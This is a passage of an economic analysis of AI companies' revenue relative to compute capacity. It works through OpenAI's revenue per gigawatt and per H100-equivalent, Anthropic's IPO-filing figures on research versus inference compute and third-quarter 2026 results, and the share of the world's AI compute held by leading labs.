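A gigawatt of chips in 2025 did far more computation than a gigawatt in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how many H100s would have matched the peak FLOP per second of OpenAI's chips. The table adds an estimate of AI work, assuming algorithmic efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate quoted earlier.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Exponent, 2023–2025 |
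|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate per GW | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10.5 billion | 1.02 |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.7 million | |
| Run rate per H100-equivalent | $20,000 | $15,000 | $11,800 | 0.81 |
| AI work, 2023 = 1 | 1 | 10 | 106 | |
| Run rate per unit of AI work, 2023 = 100 | 100 | 30 | 9 | 0.49 |

Revenue per FLOP of capacity fell 23 percent a year. Revenue per gigawatt held steady only because each gigawatt provided about 34 percent more computation every year. Revenue per unit of AI work fell more than 90 percent in two years.

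The FLOP estimates depend on which chips OpenAI used and on what it counts as power. If Friar's figures include cooling and other equipment besides computers, the number of H100-equivalents would be up to 30 percent lower in every year, but the trend would barely change. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's own customers, which might add 25 percent. That would affect the trend only if the proportion changed from year to year.

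The estimate for AI work is less reliable. It uses the general rate for the field, a 2.5-fold efficiency gain per year, and OpenAI used some of its gains for larger models and longer reasoning instead of more work of the same quality. If efficiency tripled each year, the exponent would be 0.46, so the conclusion does not depend much on the exact rate.

*The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) states the aim of getting "more useful intelligence from every unit of compute". Friar relies on the Jevons paradox to turn such gains into revenue. If OpenAI achieves this aim and its revenue stays proportional to its compute capacity in gigawatts, revenue per unit of intelligence must keep falling.

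### Revenue pays for compute

None of these exponents is the output elasticity of compute, α, because OpenAI also released better models, launched new products and gained hundreds of millions of users as its compute grew between 2023 and 2025.

Revenue growth also causes compute growth. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. That is $1.22 for every dollar of its revenue, and about $12.8 billion per GW of average capacity. A company that always spends $1.22 on compute per dollar of revenue, and always pays $12.8 billion per GW, will buy three times as much compute if its revenue triples for any reason. It will therefore always earn $10.5 billion per GW, whatever α is.

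Suppose α is 0.5. Tripling compute alone would then raise revenue by only 73 percent. If new products and new customers raise revenue by another 73 percent, revenue triples. The company can then afford to triple its compute again, and its chart looks the same as it would if α were 1.

Investors strengthen this link, because they lend or invest more when they expect more revenue. AI companies order much of their compute more than a year ahead, so their capacity in a given year reflects the revenue they and their investors forecast the year before. If the forecasts are about right, compute and revenue rise together even if extra compute adds little to revenue.

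If compute were causing the revenue growth, it would also be a strange coincidence for the exponent to stay almost exactly 1. Revenue depends on how much compute improves a model, how much customers value the improvement, how many customers are left to win and how hard rivals compete on price. All of these changed between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI also moved from improving models mainly through larger training runs to relying more on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A company would produce the same pattern without any coincidence if it spent in proportion to its revenue, or if it set prices and free use to meet a growth target.

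Some people make this argument using scaling laws. In early scaling laws, a language model's loss was roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power of -0.05, so halving the loss took twenty doublings of compute. This version of the argument is less persuasive because most of a company's revenue growth can come from running more copies of a model, which does not depend on these laws.

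Friar believes that more compute in these years would have brought in customers and revenue faster. She is probably right about some amount of extra compute, since OpenAI describes compute as its scarcest resource, and a company that has to ration its product can sell the output of another gigawatt at today's price. But OpenAI might not have been able to sell ten times as much in the same year.

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was up 1,368 percent on a year earlier, and its spending on compute and infrastructure was up 300 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Revenue therefore rose 14.7-fold while spending rose fourfold, which gives an exponent of 1.9. Two companies that sell similar products are unlikely to have α values as far apart as 1 and 1.9, so at least one of the exponents must mostly reflect something other than compute.

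### Extending the series through 2026

Friar's August essay has no new figures for OpenAI's revenue or capacity. According to Epoch AI, some outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple what it spent in 2025. To keep earning $10.5 billion per GW, OpenAI would need a revenue run rate of about $58 billion at the end of the year. If its FLOP capacity grows fourfold, as Epoch AI thinks likely, it would need about $80 billion to keep revenue per FLOP constant.

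Anthropic publishes revenue but not capacity. The table combines its revenue with other people's estimates of its power.

| | End of 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at a yearly rate | $9 billion | $46 billion | $68 billion |
| Estimated capacity | 1.4–2 GW | 2.3–2.9 GW | 3.3–3.8 GW |
| Revenue per GW | $4.5–6.4 billion | $16–20 billion | $18–21 billion |

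The figures differ in reliability:

- The two quarterly revenues come from Anthropic's prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) of shares. They are $11,555 million and $16,956 million, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and are unaudited. The first agrees with Anthropic (2026), which announced a run rate of over $47 billion in May.
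- The $9 billion run rate is the one Epoch AI uses for the start of 2026.
- The 1.4 GW comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, a rival. 22V Research (2026) pieced together the 2 GW from Anthropic's published deals.
- The capacities for 2026 assume steady percentage growth towards 5.5 GW in December, the middle of the range that unnamed forecasters gave.

Even with these uncertainties, Anthropic's revenue per GW clearly rose a great deal, from roughly half of OpenAI's figure for 2025 to between 1.5 and 2 times as much. It then changed little in the third quarter.

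Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, an outside analyst, gave a much higher estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026. He said Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, or $50 billion per gigawatt, while a megawatt cost $10 to 15 million. He was discussing what a company earns by spending on inference capacity, so the figure probably leaves out the compute Anthropic uses for research.

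Anthropic's accounts support that reading. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $5.40 for every dollar of compute used to serve paying customers or free users, close to the ratio of 5 to 1 between $50 million and $10 million. It earned $2.08 for every dollar of compute of any kind in the second quarter. At Dylan Patel's cost per megawatt, that comes to $21 billion to $31 billion per GW. This is higher than the table's estimate, perhaps because Anthropic pays less per megawatt than he assumes or had less capacity than the forecasts imply.

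### Research compute and customer compute

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives enough detail to separate the amount of compute that served customers from the revenue it earned. The third and fifth rows below follow from its figures.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
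| Revenue per dollar of all compute | $0.50 | $1.82 |
| Share of compute serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute serving paying customers | $1.14 | $6.84 |

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of total compute rose 3.7-fold because each dollar spent on serving customers brought in six times as much revenue. A company can also raise revenue per unit of compute by moving chips from research to customers, but Anthropic did the opposite, and the share of its compute serving customers fell by well over a third.

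Cheaper hardware and better algorithms explain part of this. At the rates quoted earlier (about 1.4-fold a year for hardware and 2.5- to 3-fold for algorithms), a dollar would buy 3.5 to 4.2 times as much AI work of a given quality as it did a year before. The remaining factor of 1.4 to 1.7 must come from fuller use of the chips or from work that sold for more. Competition kept lowering the price of older kinds of work, so Anthropic probably gained by selling new kinds, such as long coding tasks.

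Timing also helped. Anthropic told investors that it had bought the capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that its compute did not vary with demand in the same period. When demand surged, revenue rose while its compute bill stayed much the same. Demand exceeded what Anthropic could supply, and Tom's Hardware notes that this shortage also kept serving costs down. These gains may not last once the capacity ordered during the surge arrives. Anthropic warned that margins could shrink if new hardware arrived before the revenue to pay for it.

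The split of compute between research and serving customers makes companies difficult to compare. Epoch AI collected figures for Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic figures rely on news reports published before its prospectus.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
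| Research compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference compute | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Revenue per dollar of inference compute | $1.67 | $1.39 | $3.00 |
| Revenue per dollar of all compute | $0.66 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

Z.ai earned the most revenue per dollar of inference compute but the least per dollar of total compute, because it spent twenty times as much on research as on inference. Research compute is meant to bring in revenue later, so counting it against this year's revenue understates its value if the research succeeds. Leaving it out overstates the return on compute, since customers would soon move to a rival if research stopped.

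The same arithmetic limits forecasts of tenfold yearly revenue growth. For revenue to grow that fast while compute only triples each year, revenue per unit of compute has to rise 3.3-fold in the first year and 11-fold over two years. Anthropic could raise its revenue per unit of compute by a factor of at most about 3.7 by moving all its research compute to serving customers, but it could do this only once and would have to stop its research.

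Some people concluded from this that Anthropic could not keep growing so fast. Its revenue run rate then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion. The arithmetic was correct that constant returns could not explain such growth, but revenue per unit of compute rose enough to sustain it.

### What the latest compute cost and earned

Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter, compared with 144 percent in the quarter before, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations and on $5 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute it had ordered years ahead.

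The short-term rentals are informative because they were the last units of compute Anthropic added. Anthropic paid a premium for them, which shows that it expected them to be worth at least their price, counting their value for research, for keeping customers it would otherwise have lost and for future sales. The accounts do not show whether the rentals brought in that much revenue.

A rough calculation suggests that the ratio of revenue to compute at least stopped rising. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and about $5 billion on everything else.

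1. Total costs in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, or $15.5 billion without the donation charge.
2. If other costs stayed at $5 billion, compute cost about $10.5 billion and each dollar of it earned $1.61.
3. If other costs grew as fast as revenue, to $7.3 billion, compute cost about $8.2 billion and each dollar of it earned $2.06.

In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar spent on compute. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, so each additional dollar of compute spending came with between $1.09 and $2.07 of additional revenue, down from about $3 between the first and second quarters. This decline is consistent with diminishing returns, but it could have other causes. The short-term compute cost more per unit, so the increase in spending overstates how much computing capacity Anthropic added. Based on the estimated capacities,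 revenue per GW did not fall.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong new model from OpenAI. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer quarter, and he expects growth to pick up again. If he is right, third-quarter growth reflects competition between AI companies more than demand for AI.

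Usage data could show how much of a change in revenue comes from quantity and how much from price, but only if a company reports usage and revenue for the same products. Google's token counts, quoted earlier, don't qualify because they include free services. Token counts can also fall while the amount of work rises. Friar reports that GPT-5.6 Sol set a new high on a coding index with 54 percent fewer output tokens than another leading model. A customer who switched from that model to Sol might get more work done while paying for fewer than half as many tokens.

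Anthropic estimates that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47 percent. This implies that average prices fell by only about 3 percent in three months, while the price of AI work of a fixed quality fell far more. Customers mostly used the gains from better technology to get better models rather than to pay less for the same quality.

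The next year will test whether revenue can keep up with compute. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due by September 2027. To earn $2.08 for each dollar of that $70.7 billion, Anthropic would need about $147 billion of revenue in that year, more than twice its third-quarter rate. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will together cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity.

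Anthropic is paying for part of this with money from investors. It had raised $141 billion by June and expects about $85 billion more from its IPO and a private sale of shares.

### Who uses the rest of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The total is probably still below half when xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta are included. These estimates are tentative, partly because nobody outside Google and Meta knows how those companies divide their chips between their laboratories and other uses.

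The other half or more runs models from smaller AI companies, open-weight models, image and video generators, scientific models and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Google devotes about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, which rents some of it to outside customers.

Very little is known about how much revenue AI compute generates. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.7 million H100-equivalents and annualized revenue of about $29 billion, or roughly $10,700 per H100-equivalent. If 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide, the other 13.3 million would have had to generate about $143 billion a year to match that rate.

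Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 5 percent yearly rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30 percent rise in time spent on Instagram videos. Epoch AI thinks such improvements at Meta over several years could easily be worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Meta records that income as advertising revenue, but it would have earned much of its advertising revenue with less compute, so the total doesn't show how much the additional compute earned. Cloud companies' rental income doesn't show this either, because the rent OpenAI pays to Microsoft comes partly from subscriptions that OpenAI has already counted as revenue.

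Published revenue per unit of compute therefore comes from a minority of chips, at companies that grew quickly enough to publicise it. If less successful users of compute earn less, the average for the whole industry is lower. OpenAI's ratio may also have stayed constant partly because the company started with a small share of compute. A company that expands by outbidding others can move chips from less valuable uses to more valuable ones. When Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data centre from xAI, Anthropic's compute grew by about 300,000 H100-equivalents, but the deal added nothing to the world's total.

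This kind of expansion has a limit. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two leading companies together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.
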